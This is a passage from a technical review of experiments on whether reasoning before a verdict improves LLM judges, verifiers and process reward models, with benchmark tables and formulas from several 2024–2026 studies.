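The verifier does not always detect errors so clearly. In a MATH problem about finding the equation of a line, the candidate solution simplifies $-1 + \tfrac{3}{2}(x-8)$ to $\tfrac{3}{2}x - \tfrac{23}{2}$ instead of $\tfrac{3}{2}x - 13$. The scalar verifier scored it 0.827 and the reasoning verifier 0.438. If individual rationales end near 0 or 1, as they usually do, roughly two in five did not identify the error.

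### The verifier without its reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also trained the direct version, which writes no rationale. It used the same base models and correctness labels, and it too was trained to write solutions. In best-of-N selection, it was comparable to the scalar verifier or slightly better. Expressing the score as a word therefore helped little by itself, and gains were substantial only when the verifier wrote a rationale first.

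Voting does not explain all of this gain. On college mathematics, even a single rationale could beat the scalar verifier.

The training data is harder to rule out as a cause, because only the reasoning verifier learned from worked explanations. The verifier was clearly worse when Gemini wrote these explanations without a reference solution, and training on several explanations per solution helped. The explanations might teach a verifier more mathematics, so that it judges better even without writing out its reasoning. Training a model on explanations and then preventing it from writing them would test this.

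Reasoning without training was not enough either. Even with written rationales and 32 votes, the prompted Gemini judge did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers, which were built on smaller, less capable models.

### Thinking on and off in one model

Some newer models make the comparison simpler because their reasoning can be switched on or off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, can write a long chain of thought before answering or skip it, with the same weights. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used this switch with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which the better answer is known. They saw each pair in both orders. RewardBench's Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code, and its other categories cover ordinary chat, deliberately difficult chat comparisons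 and safety.

The researchers also gave the non-thinking judge other kinds of help. The table shows accuracy and computation for the 4-billion-parameter model. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the plain non-thinking judge, averaged over the four categories.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
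| No thinking, several judgements combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3 |
| No thinking, seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| No thinking, reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| No thinking, written criteria | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Thinking raised accuracy on mathematics and code by 19 points. Across the four categories, it added an average of 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Combining several non-thinking judgements used three times the computation and added 0.9 points, so extra computation without reasoning helped little here. These multiples look low because they include processing the question and both answers, which takes the same computation in either mode. Waiting time probably rises by more than the multiples suggest.

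Thinking also introduced some errors. In the Reasoning category, the thinking judge was right and the non-thinking judge wrong on 16.6% of items, while the reverse was true on 1.7%. The figures were 22.5% and 4.0% for difficult chat comparisons. They were almost equal for ordinary chat, at 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking made little difference where the non-thinking judge already did well.

The exception was safety, where a judge given written criteria reached 95.3% without thinking, against 87.7% for the thinking judge. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on applying a specific policy, which the criteria provide, including what a proper refusal contains and when refusing is excessive. A judge cannot work out such rules from the two answers alone.

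The smallest model gained 19 points on mathematics and code but stayed below the 50% that guessing would give on safety and difficult chat. Some of that shortfall may be due to outputs with no readable verdict, which made up 4% and 7% of its thinking outputs in those categories. Thinking does not make up for a judge being too weak for the task, as Song and colleagues' results on the generation-verification gap would suggest.

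Jayarao and colleagues then tested whether irrelevant changes would alter the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts. When they swapped the order of the answers, the verdict stayed the same in 83.4% of cases without thinking and 91.3% with it. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the figures were 73.9% and 83.5%. When the judge was told that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, they were 86.6% and 91.8%. But in difficult chat comparisons, naming the supposed writer of an answer, such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", changed the verdict slightly more often with thinking than without. Thinking also improved accuracy beyond English, raising the average across 23 languages from 75.6% to 84.5%.

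Because the weights are identical, differences in size or training data cannot explain these results. But Qwen3's developers trained it to use its thinking mode well, so turning thinking on or off shows how much this particular model relies on it. A model trained from the start to judge in a single pass might lose less without thinking.

### Judging code

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 judges on harder material in *CodeJudgeBench*. They collected answers to competition programming problems from strong models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to write a program, repair a faulty one, or predict the correct output for a test case. The researchers then made 5,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. They used hidden tests to establish which answer was correct, but the judges could not run any code.

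Guessing would score 50%, and judges without extended thinking scored below 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 59.1%, and Self-Taught-70B, which was trained specifically as a judge, reached 56.4%. Two scalar reward models trained on 89,000 pairs of programs scored 52.9% and 55.3%. Among the thinking models, Qwen3-8B scored 65.6%, QwQ-32B 76.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.1%.

Apart from the scalar models, the judges without extended thinking also wrote a rationale before their verdict. On this benchmark, judges using a conventional chain of thought scored only slightly above chance. The large improvement came with models trained to reason at length. "With reasoning" can therefore mean very different things in different experiments.

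Most of these comparisons are between unrelated models. The closest match is between two 32-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Coder, with extra training on code, scored 57.2%, and R1-Distill-Qwen, trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, scored 67.7%. RM-R1-32B, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with further training as a judge, scored lower, at 62.6%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little code.

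Even good thinking judges had trouble telling correct programs from incorrect ones when they scored each program separately from 1 to 5. QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46.1% of pairs and the incorrect one in 7.3%, and the remaining 46.6% were ties. Direct comparison avoids ties, but the order of the answers then affects accuracy, by up to 14 points for some models.

A judge's small weaknesses add up when it must choose from a larger group. Jiang and colleagues took five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to each incorrect one in separate comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases with programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 42.5% with its own. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics: a given judge helped less as the model writing the solutions became more capable.

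### Reasoning about each step

Judging each step, as a process reward model does, is a stricter test than judging the whole solution, because the judge must locate any error. The usual benchmark, ProcessBench, contains solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without errors, so a judge cannot do well by accepting or rejecting everything.

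*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined reasoning with code execution. For each step, its judge writes an analysis and then a short program to check the step. An interpreter runs the program and inserts the output into the judge's text, and the judge then gives its verdict.

To obtain training labels without human annotators, they let a model complete each partial solution many times and counted how often it reached the right answer. They labelled a step as good if

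$$\frac{\text{success rate after the step}}{\text{success rate before the step}} \ge 0.8.$$

If 60% of completions succeed before a step and 30% succeed after it, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as bad, even though the right answer is still reachable. QwQ-32B wrote the analyses and programs. The researchers discarded a solution if QwQ's judgment of any step differed from its label, which removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples.

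A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the same data but without analysis or code had an F1 score of 60.0. Including both raised the score to 75.2 with one sample per step, and using eight votes raised it to 80.5.

Zhao and colleagues also varied what the judge trained on and what it wrote when tested. All the versions below used eight votes except the first, which had nothing to vote on.

| Trained to write | Wrote when tested | F1 |
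|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Verdict only | 60.0 |
| Code | Code that nobody ran | 64.2 |
| Code | Code with its output | 69.6 |
| Analysis | Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Code with its output, no analysis | 66.5 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis, no code | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code with its output | 80.5 |

This is close to the control that Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacked. The last three rows use one trained model, which had seen all the analyses in training. When it had to skip the analysis, its score fell from 80.5 to 66.5, below the 69.6 of a model that had never trained on analyses. Training on good analyses helped only when the judge could write its own. Part of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar format, since the model had learned to write an analysis before its code.

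Running the code also raised the code-only judge's score from 64.2 to 69.6. This added only the program's output to the text, so the gain came almost entirely from the new information rather than the extra length. Running the code helped much less when the judge also had a written analysis.

Scalar judges can close much of the gap with more data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scalar model of the same size, scored 73.5 after training on about 344,000 examples, 1.7 points below GenPRM's score with one sample. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3. Reasoning may therefore help most when labels are scarce.

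In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested how few labels a reasoning judge needs. They had a version of QwQ-32B write long checks of mathematics solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled every step. The researchers kept the first 1,000 checks that had the right format, stayed under a length limit and agreed with the human label on every step. This used about 8,000 step labels. They then trained reasoning models on these checks and called the result ThinkPRM. Training the largest model took 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor.

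ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than scalar judges trained from the same base models on all 712,000 labels, and it used about 1% of those labels. That 1% excludes the reasoning skill that the base models had already acquired from DeepSeek-R1 and the knowledge in QwQ's checks. Developers who already have a good reasoning model do save on annotation, but the total supervision behind ThinkPRM is much larger than 8,000 labels.

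Training partly taught the models to finish their checks. Before training, the prompted models often tried to solve the problem from scratch, repeated themselves or ran out of space before giving a verdict. Correct checks by the 14-billion-parameter model usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many incorrect ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. The smallest model gained more than 70 F1 points from the 1,000 training examples, which is too much to attribute to better mathematics alone.

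Khalifa and colleagues also tested ThinkPRM outside mathematics. In best-of-N selection, it beat the scalar judge by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on programming problems. Those margins amount to about seven of the 86 physics questions and about nine of the 200 programming problems. The results are encouraging, but the tests are too small to establish that step-by-step judges work well across subjects.

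### A comparison across 14 subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of this kind in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained four kinds of judge from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model: scalar and generative judges of whole solutions, and scalar and generative judges of steps. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice examination covering 14 subject categories, including law, history, health and engineering. Both generative judges wrote ten rationales per solution and averaged the resulting scores.

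The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each judge chose from 16 solutions. The rows are the models that wrote the solutions.

| Writer | Majority vote, no judge | Scalar, whole solution | Scalar, steps | Generative, whole solution | Generative, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
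| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative judge of whole solutions scored highest in every row, 2 to 5 points above the better scalar judge. This extends Zhang and colleagues' result well beyond mathematics. Lee and colleagues call the generative step judge "not competitive", which fits how far it scored below the generative judge of whole solutions. But compared with the scalar judges, it was slightly worse on solutions from three models and slightly better on those from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

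In mathematics alone, the same researchers reproduced the earlier findings. Both generative judges beat both scalar ones, and the step judge was only slightly behind the judge of whole solutions. The researchers offer several reasons why the step judge fell further behind in the wider test.

One is the length of the solutions. A step judge rejects a solution if it finds fault with any step, so each step is another chance to reject a correct solution by mistake. If a judge accepts each correct step 98% of the time, independently, it accepts a correct 5-step solution 90% of the time but a correct 30-step solution only 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\Delta$ the error in the logarithm of the solution's score. If the error on a step has an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$, and only errors up to $k$ steps apart are correlated,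 with a covariance no lower than $-\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided the bracket is positive. The bound proved for judges of whole solutions does not depend on length, but the proof assumes that the variance of the judge's error stays bounded at every length. The theorem therefore describes how step errors accumulate, but does not prove that a judge of whole solutions stays accurate on long ones.

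The measurements are consistent with this. As solutions grew longer, both step judges became less accurate relative to the judges of whole solutions. Across the 14 subjects, the generative step judge's advantage over a majority vote tended to be smaller in subjects with longer average solutions (correlation −0.61), while the advantage of the generative judge of whole solutions tended to be larger (+0.40).

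Another reason is that some solutions recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. Step judges learn to stop at the first error and reject the solution, so they do badly on these cases, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. This is a fault in best-of-N scoring, which rewards only the final answer, but a teacher or a mathematician might want the judge to reject a flawed argument.

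The training data was also worse. No human had labelled the steps in the 14 subjects, so Llama-3.1-70B labelled them. A rationale entered the step judge's training set only if it agreed with Llama's label on every step up to the first error. This filter removed many long solutions, because they have more steps on which to disagree. Only 28% of the rationales passed, compared with 51% for the judge of whole solutions. In engineering, 13.5% passed. The step judge therefore trained mostly on short solutions and then had to judge longer ones, and it gained least in the subjects where the lengths differed most.

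However, attempts to repair the data barely helped. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the rationales and reduced the mismatch in length by about a third, but the score with Llama-3.1-8B's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Having Gemini 2.0 Flash revise the step labels brought a similar gain without reducing the mismatch. The mismatch may be one cause among several, or it may be largest in subjects that are hard for other reasons.

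ThinkPRM used the same kind of strict filter and found that checking every step gave better training data than checking only the final verdict. But its labels came from people and covered only mathematics. Together, the two studies suggest that reasoning about each step is worthwhile when the step labels are reliable and the solutions are fairly short. Otherwise, a judge that reasons freely about the whole solution is safer.

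The generative judge of whole solutions is also slower than the scalar one. Lee and colleagues measured 0.0571 seconds per solution for the generative judge and 0.0005 for the scalar judge, or 114 times as long. That time could be used to generate more candidate solutions instead, which is the basis of the compute-matched criticism of generative verifiers.

### What an on-off comparison can establish

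Switching off reasoning in an otherwise identical judge can show that its accuracy depends on writing before it gives a verdict. The Qwen3 and GenPRM results show this clearly for mathematics, but they don't show which part of the writing matters. When He et al. replaced the chain of thought of small problem-solving models with unrelated text, accuracy fell sharply. None of the experiments on judges described here tested irrelevant text of equal length.

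Agreement with an answer key is also weak evidence that a verifier's rationale is sound. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The candidate solution correctly finds a total of 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12% instead of 20%. The verifier marked the correct total as a mistake before finding the real mistake in the next step. Its final "No" counts as a success, but the same rationale would have failed on ProcessBench, where a judge must identify the first wrong step.

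The judges in these experiments assessed answers from models that had not trained on the judges' scores. The same is true of best-of-N selection, so the results apply to it fairly directly. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not measure how easily a policy trained by reinforcement learning could find wrong answers that the judge accepts.

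## Experiments on open-ended preferences

Careful reasoning leads a judge towards the label when it checks a sum, but may not when the label is a person's preference, because people weigh the merits of an answer differently and rarely state the weights. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges that can see images, includes a typical case. A model has to tell a comic panel as a story for a blind person, without mentioning the white rectangles that label the characters. One answer follows the instructions, while the other describes the picture in more detail but mentions the rectangles and invents the colours of the shirts. Human annotators preferred the first answer for completeness and factual accuracy, and the second for its use of visual detail. A judge could notice all of this and still not know which answer a given person would choose.

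### Writing a critique before the score

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison on general chat data. Their hybrid model writes a critique of one answer, and a small added layer then turns the prompt, answer and critique into a score.

Training such a model takes several steps. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote critiques of pairs of answers, and the reward model learned to imitate them. It then wrote critiques $\hat c$ of its own for the same answers, and these replaced the originals. In the last step the model trained on both tasks at once, with the Bradley-Terry loss for the scores and the next-token loss for the critiques:

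$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+},\hat c^{+}) - r(x,y^{-},\hat c^{-})\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}.$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the other one. The second term keeps the model from forgetting how to write critiques.

The baseline was an ordinary scalar reward model built from the same Llama-3 base model and trained on the same pairs. On RewardBench, adding critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 at 70 billion, with gains in all four categories. In chat and safety, the 8-billion-parameter model with critiques beat the 70-billion-parameter model without them.

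The benefit was smaller in best-of-N selection. Ankner and colleagues took 500 demanding user requests from the ArenaHard benchmark, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each, and compared the selected answers with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. Selecting with critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points for the small reward model and 0.89 for the large one. Training the scoring layer on the 405-billion-parameter model's critiques instead lowered the win rates by 3.31 and 1.56 points, putting both models below their scalar baselines. A scoring layer trained only on expert critiques apparently does not learn to use weaker ones well.

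Llama-3.1-405B picked the preferred answer in every training pair, wrote the example critiques, and picked the winners on ArenaHard, so these figures do not show how well the reward model predicts people's choices. The critiques may therefore have taught the reward model which qualities Llama favours, information that the scalar model never received. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead trains judges with critiques written by people.

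Averaging over several critiques added little, at most 0.70 points for the small model and 0.49 for the large one on reasoning tasks. In the abstract of a workshop version, Ankner and colleagues suggest another advantage of critiques, which is that they can account for several people's preferences, whereas a scalar model learns the average. But tests of prompted judges suggest that a rationale can also narrow the range of views that the score reflects.

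### How a rationale can discard information

When a judge grades two answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, it assigns a probability to each grade, as in this made-up example.

| Grade | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 30% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 40% | 10% |
| Mean | 7.3 | 6.6 |

The most probable grade is 7 for both answers, so a program that reads only the written grade records a tie. But A's mean is 0.7 higher, because the remaining probability leans towards 8 for A and towards 6 for B. If the judge instead writes a rationale for each answer first, and then settles on each grade as often as the table indicates, A gets the higher grade in 57% of cases, the two tie in 32%, and B wins in 11%. Counting a tie as half a success, the judge is right 73% of the time, whereas comparing the original means would favour A every time. The mean is better here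 only because the spread reflects a real difference in quality rather than noise.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on four prompted judges, the kind Mahan and colleagues use as a baseline for trained judges. Each judge either gave a grade directly or wrote a brief explanation first. The researchers then took either the judge's most probable grade or the mean of its distribution over grades. On RewardBench, explaining first reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's grades from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The table shows the judges' accuracy on RewardBench when they graded each answer separately.

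| Judge | Top grade, with reasoning | Top grade, without | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points when the researchers used the top grade and 6.5 points when they used the mean. Nearly all of the gain came from the small judges, and GPT-4o hardly changed. Across all the tests that used the mean grade, direct grading, without reasoning, was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. These include tests on MT-Bench, with labels on which human raters agreed unanimously. Direct grading there raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 78.7% to 81.5% when it graded answers separately, while GPT-4o's fell from 83.6% to 83.2%.

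When the small judges had to pick the better of two answers instead of grading them, they did better with reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it gave no explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is hard enough for a small model that reasoning helps more than the lost spread in its judgments hurts.

Reasoning hurt accuracy on mathematics and code as well as on matters of taste. On RewardBench's mathematics and code items, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.9% when it graded without explaining. Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite with a Qwen3 judge, which gained 19 points on the same category by thinking, but their judge compared two answers after a long chain of thought, while Llama graded one answer at a time after a brief explanation. A few sentences of explanation may commit a judge to a grade but be too short for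 it to find a mistake.

The experiment also used only one rationale per judgement. For a grade $S$ and a rationale $v$, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid v)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_v\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid v]\big).$$

A judge's uncertainty has two parts: the doubt that remains after it has written a rationale, and the variation between rationales. Reasoning can shrink the first part while the second grows, but a single rationale reveals only the first, so the judge can look overconfident. Sampling many rationales and averaging their grades would capture both parts but take much more compute, and Wang and colleagues did not try it. One short rationale can therefore be worse than none if a program would otherwise use the full distribution of grades. *Constitutional AI* reported the same overconfidence in 2022 and clamped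 the probabilities.

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) argues that human ratings of one answer form a distribution, so a judge that gives a single verdict loses part of what the raters expressed. It trains judges to reproduce the whole distribution.

### Thinking on and off against human labels

*Multi-Crit* allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of task. Its judges see an image, a question and two answers, and decide which answer is better on one named criterion, such as completeness, clarity or factual accuracy. Nine doctoral students labeled the data, with three students per item, and Xiong and colleagues kept a label only if at least two students agreed on it and none chose the opposite answer. The open-ended part has 299 prompts, including image descriptions and everyday questions, and the reasoning part has 126, including mathematics and puzzles. In the reasoning part,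 the two answers to a prompt are either both correct or both wrong, so judges also cannot use an answer key to pick the better one.

The experiment compared thinking and non-thinking versions of four judges. The two InternVL3.5 models use the same weights with thinking on or off. The Qwen3-VL versions were trained separately, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of thinking from that of training. The table shows average accuracy across the criteria.

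| Judge | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Reasoning tasks, no thinking | Reasoning tasks, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2% | 60.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4% | 65.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% | 73.9% |

Thinking helped both small judges, about twice as much on reasoning tasks as on open-ended ones. It had no measurable effect on the large judges on open-ended tasks, where a change of 0.6 points is about six of the 1,000 judgements. On reasoning tasks, one large judge improved and the other got slightly worse. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the larger models already apply the criteria without writing out their reasoning.

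That explanation is incomplete, because the large judges were still wrong on about a third of the open-ended items and had plenty of room to improve. Part of the reason is that the benchmark is deliberately hard. It excludes every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all preferred the same answer, so it probably contains few cases that a little thought would settle. The annotators also agreed less on the open-ended items than on the reasoning ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the filtering removed the clearest disagreements. Judging the remaining items may depend less on finding facts than on knowing how people apply a word like "expressive".

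Voting also gave mixed results. Taking the majority vote of several runs raised the share of open-ended prompts on which OpenAI's o4-mini got every criterion right from 32.8% to 37.1%. GPT-4o gained a similar amount, but the other judges showed no consistent trend.

### Breadth for preferences, depth for correctness

Changing the kind of reasoning may help with preferences even if adding more does not reliably help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, propose that a judge should consider many criteria when assessing preferences (breadth) and work through the problem when assessing correctness (depth). They built training examples of both kinds from ordinary rationales. A language model first split each rationale into units, each with a criterion, an assessment of the two answers on it, and a verdict.

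To build a breadth rationale, they sampled several rationales for the same pair of answers, pooled the units, merged duplicates and dropped the criteria that came up least often. To build a depth rationale, they had a model solve the user's task, kept at most about three criteria, and rewrote each assessment in light of that solution.

Two of the paper's examples show the intended difference between breadth and depth rationales. In the first, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One answer is detailed but in English, and the other is in Japanese. The breadth rationale includes language as a criterion and picks the Japanese answer, while the depth rationale concentrates on the history and picks the English one. The second is a chemistry question about which reaction is most likely to occur. The breadth rationale picks a wrong answer because that answer discusses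 every option. The depth rationale shows that zinc reacts with silver nitrate and picks the answer that gives this reaction.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 9,000 such rationales, with breadth for preference items and depth for correctness items. They then used reinforcement learning on another 21,000 items, with a reward that depended only on whether the verdict matched the label. They trained other versions on breadth alone, depth alone, or ordinary rationales. They tested the models on five reward-model benchmarks, whose items they divided into preference and correctness groups. The table shows average accuracy on each group after the model learned to imitate the rationales and again after reinforcement learning.

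| Training rationales | Preference, imitation | Correctness, imitation | Preference, reinforcement | Correctness, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth only | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth only | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Both, matched to the task | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After imitation, the averages fit the proposal. Breadth helped with preferences and hurt correctness, and depth did the reverse. After reinforcement learning, the depth-only judge matched the breadth-only judge on preferences and remained well ahead on correctness. There is therefore little reason to use breadth alone in a fully trained judge, although the mixture still beat depth alone by 1.6 points on preferences and 1.0 on correctness.

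The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. The next table shows how breadth and depth changed accuracy after imitation, in percentage points relative to ordinary rationales.

| Rationale and items | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth, preference | +2.1 | +3.6 | +2.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Depth, preference | −1.3 | −5.3 | +7.3 | −10.4 | −1.5 |
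| Breadth, correctness | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.6 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Depth, correctness | +3.9 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −5.3 | about +5 |

Depth gave by far the largest gain on RM-Bench's preference items and by far the largest loss on RMB's. A simple division into preference and correctness does not predict this difference. Depth's gain on correctness came entirely from RewardBench and PPE.

Length does not explain the mixture's lead over breadth or depth alone. Its rationales averaged 731 tokens, compared with 824 for breadth and 702 for depth. The judge also became better at choosing between breadth and depth during reinforcement learning. The share of its rationales with the structure intended for the type of task rose from 73% after imitation to 95%, although the reward did not depend on structure. This suggests that choosing the intended structure helped the judge reach the right verdict.

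Merging four rationales worked better than merging fewer, but keeping only the ten most frequent criteria worked better than keeping all of them. *Multi-Crit* gives a possible reason for caution about long lists of criteria. Xiong and colleagues asked judges to assess all the criteria in one response instead of separately, so each verdict became part of the input for the next criterion. The verdicts became more alike. On open-ended prompts where people's preferences differed between criteria, GPT-4o noticed the conflict in 66% of cases when it assessed the criteria separately and 39% when it assessed them together. The other three judges also noticed fewer conflicts in the joint format, though the drops were much smaller and GPT-5's overall accuracy rose.

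Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared kinds of reasoning but did not train a judge that writes no rationale. The nearest substitute is Skywork-Reward-8B, a scalar model with a different base model and training data. It averaged 76.5% over the five complete benchmarks, almost the same as the judge with ordinary rationales (76.9%) and below the mixed judge (79.4%). The scalar model beat the mixed judge by about two points on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, but trailed it on RM-Bench by the widest margin, 72.4% to 82.7%.

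### Reasoning effort when judging agents

A judge can help an agent, a model that acts step by step in an environment, to plan by estimating its progress towards a goal. The agent may be a third of the way there, so this judgement is neither a matter of taste nor simply right or wrong. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such estimates in five text-based environments, including household chores, science experiments and online shopping. In one task the agent must put a hot potato on the dining table. The progress label rises in equal steps as an expert finds the potato, picks it up, heats it and delivers it, while random actions that achieve nothing are labelled zero.

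The error measure depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's estimates and the labels:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Perfect estimates have an error of 0, and estimates unrelated to the labels have an error of about 0.71. Qwen3-14B had an average error of 0.424 when prompted to answer immediately by intuition, and 0.349 when prompted to analyze first. The error fell most in the science environment, from 0.542 to 0.371, and least in the household environment, from 0.395 to 0.370.

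Another model, gpt-oss-20b, always reasons but has a setting for how much. Raising it from low to medium reduced the error only from 0.324 to 0.322. These figures come from different models, so they do not form a single curve, but they fit the idea that most of the benefit comes from reasoning at all and little from reasoning longer. The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the task. In Shen and colleagues' own method, the model lists the objects in the environment and their properties, and a program computes progress from the list. Setting gpt-oss-20b's thinking to medium for this task reduced the error from 0.36 to 0.30.

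A scalar model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on examples from all five environments, had an error of 0.282, lower than that of any of these prompted judges. When it was trained on just one environment, its average error across the five was between 0.476 and 0.597, higher than that of Qwen3-14B answering by intuition. The small scalar model was therefore cheaper and more accurate for a developer with labels from the right tasks, but the reasoning judges had the advantage when such labels were missing.

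## Experiments that give the judge more compute

A developer can use extra compute to have a judge write several judgements of the same answers, think longer before reaching a verdict, or revise its verdict afterwards. Researchers have tested the first two methods directly on judges, but the evidence on revision is mostly indirect. A simpler option is to use the same compute to generate more answers to choose from.

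### A judge that writes its own criteria

Liu and colleagues designed their reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, to benefit from repeated sampling. They built it on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The model first writes "principles", which are weighted criteria for the question at hand. For one programming question, it gave correctness 40%, readability 30%, special cases 20% and efficiency 10%. It then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Because each sample can use different criteria, repeated sampling can assess the answers from several angles.

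A small test had suggested that good principles help a judge. The researchers had GPT-4o write principles and judge answers with them, then kept the principles that led to the right verdict. On RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, the ordinary chat version of Gemma-2-27B judged 59.1% correctly without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The 68.0% somewhat overstates the benefit, because the filter used the correct verdicts and so favoured principles on which the better answer happened to win. Still, the result led the researchers to aim for a judge that could write such principles without knowing the verdict.

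Training has two stages. In the first, called rejective fine-tuning, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote three judgements of each set of answers. The researchers discarded every judgement that failed to give the best answer the highest score, along with sets that were too easy. When all three judgements of a set were wrong, they sampled one more with the best answer named in the prompt. These hinted judgements sometimes stated the given conclusion without any analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. The model being trained then learned to imitate the remaining 186,000 examples and about a million general instruction examples.

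In the second stage, rule-based reinforcement learning, the model writes four judgements of each set, and a fixed rule rewards each one:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the best answer alone gets the highest score,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the label favours answer B, scores of (5, 6) and (1, 5) both earn +1, while (7, 6) and a tie earn −1. A penalty keeps the judge close to its starting point. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the judge collapsed on some kinds of items, including ordinary chat.

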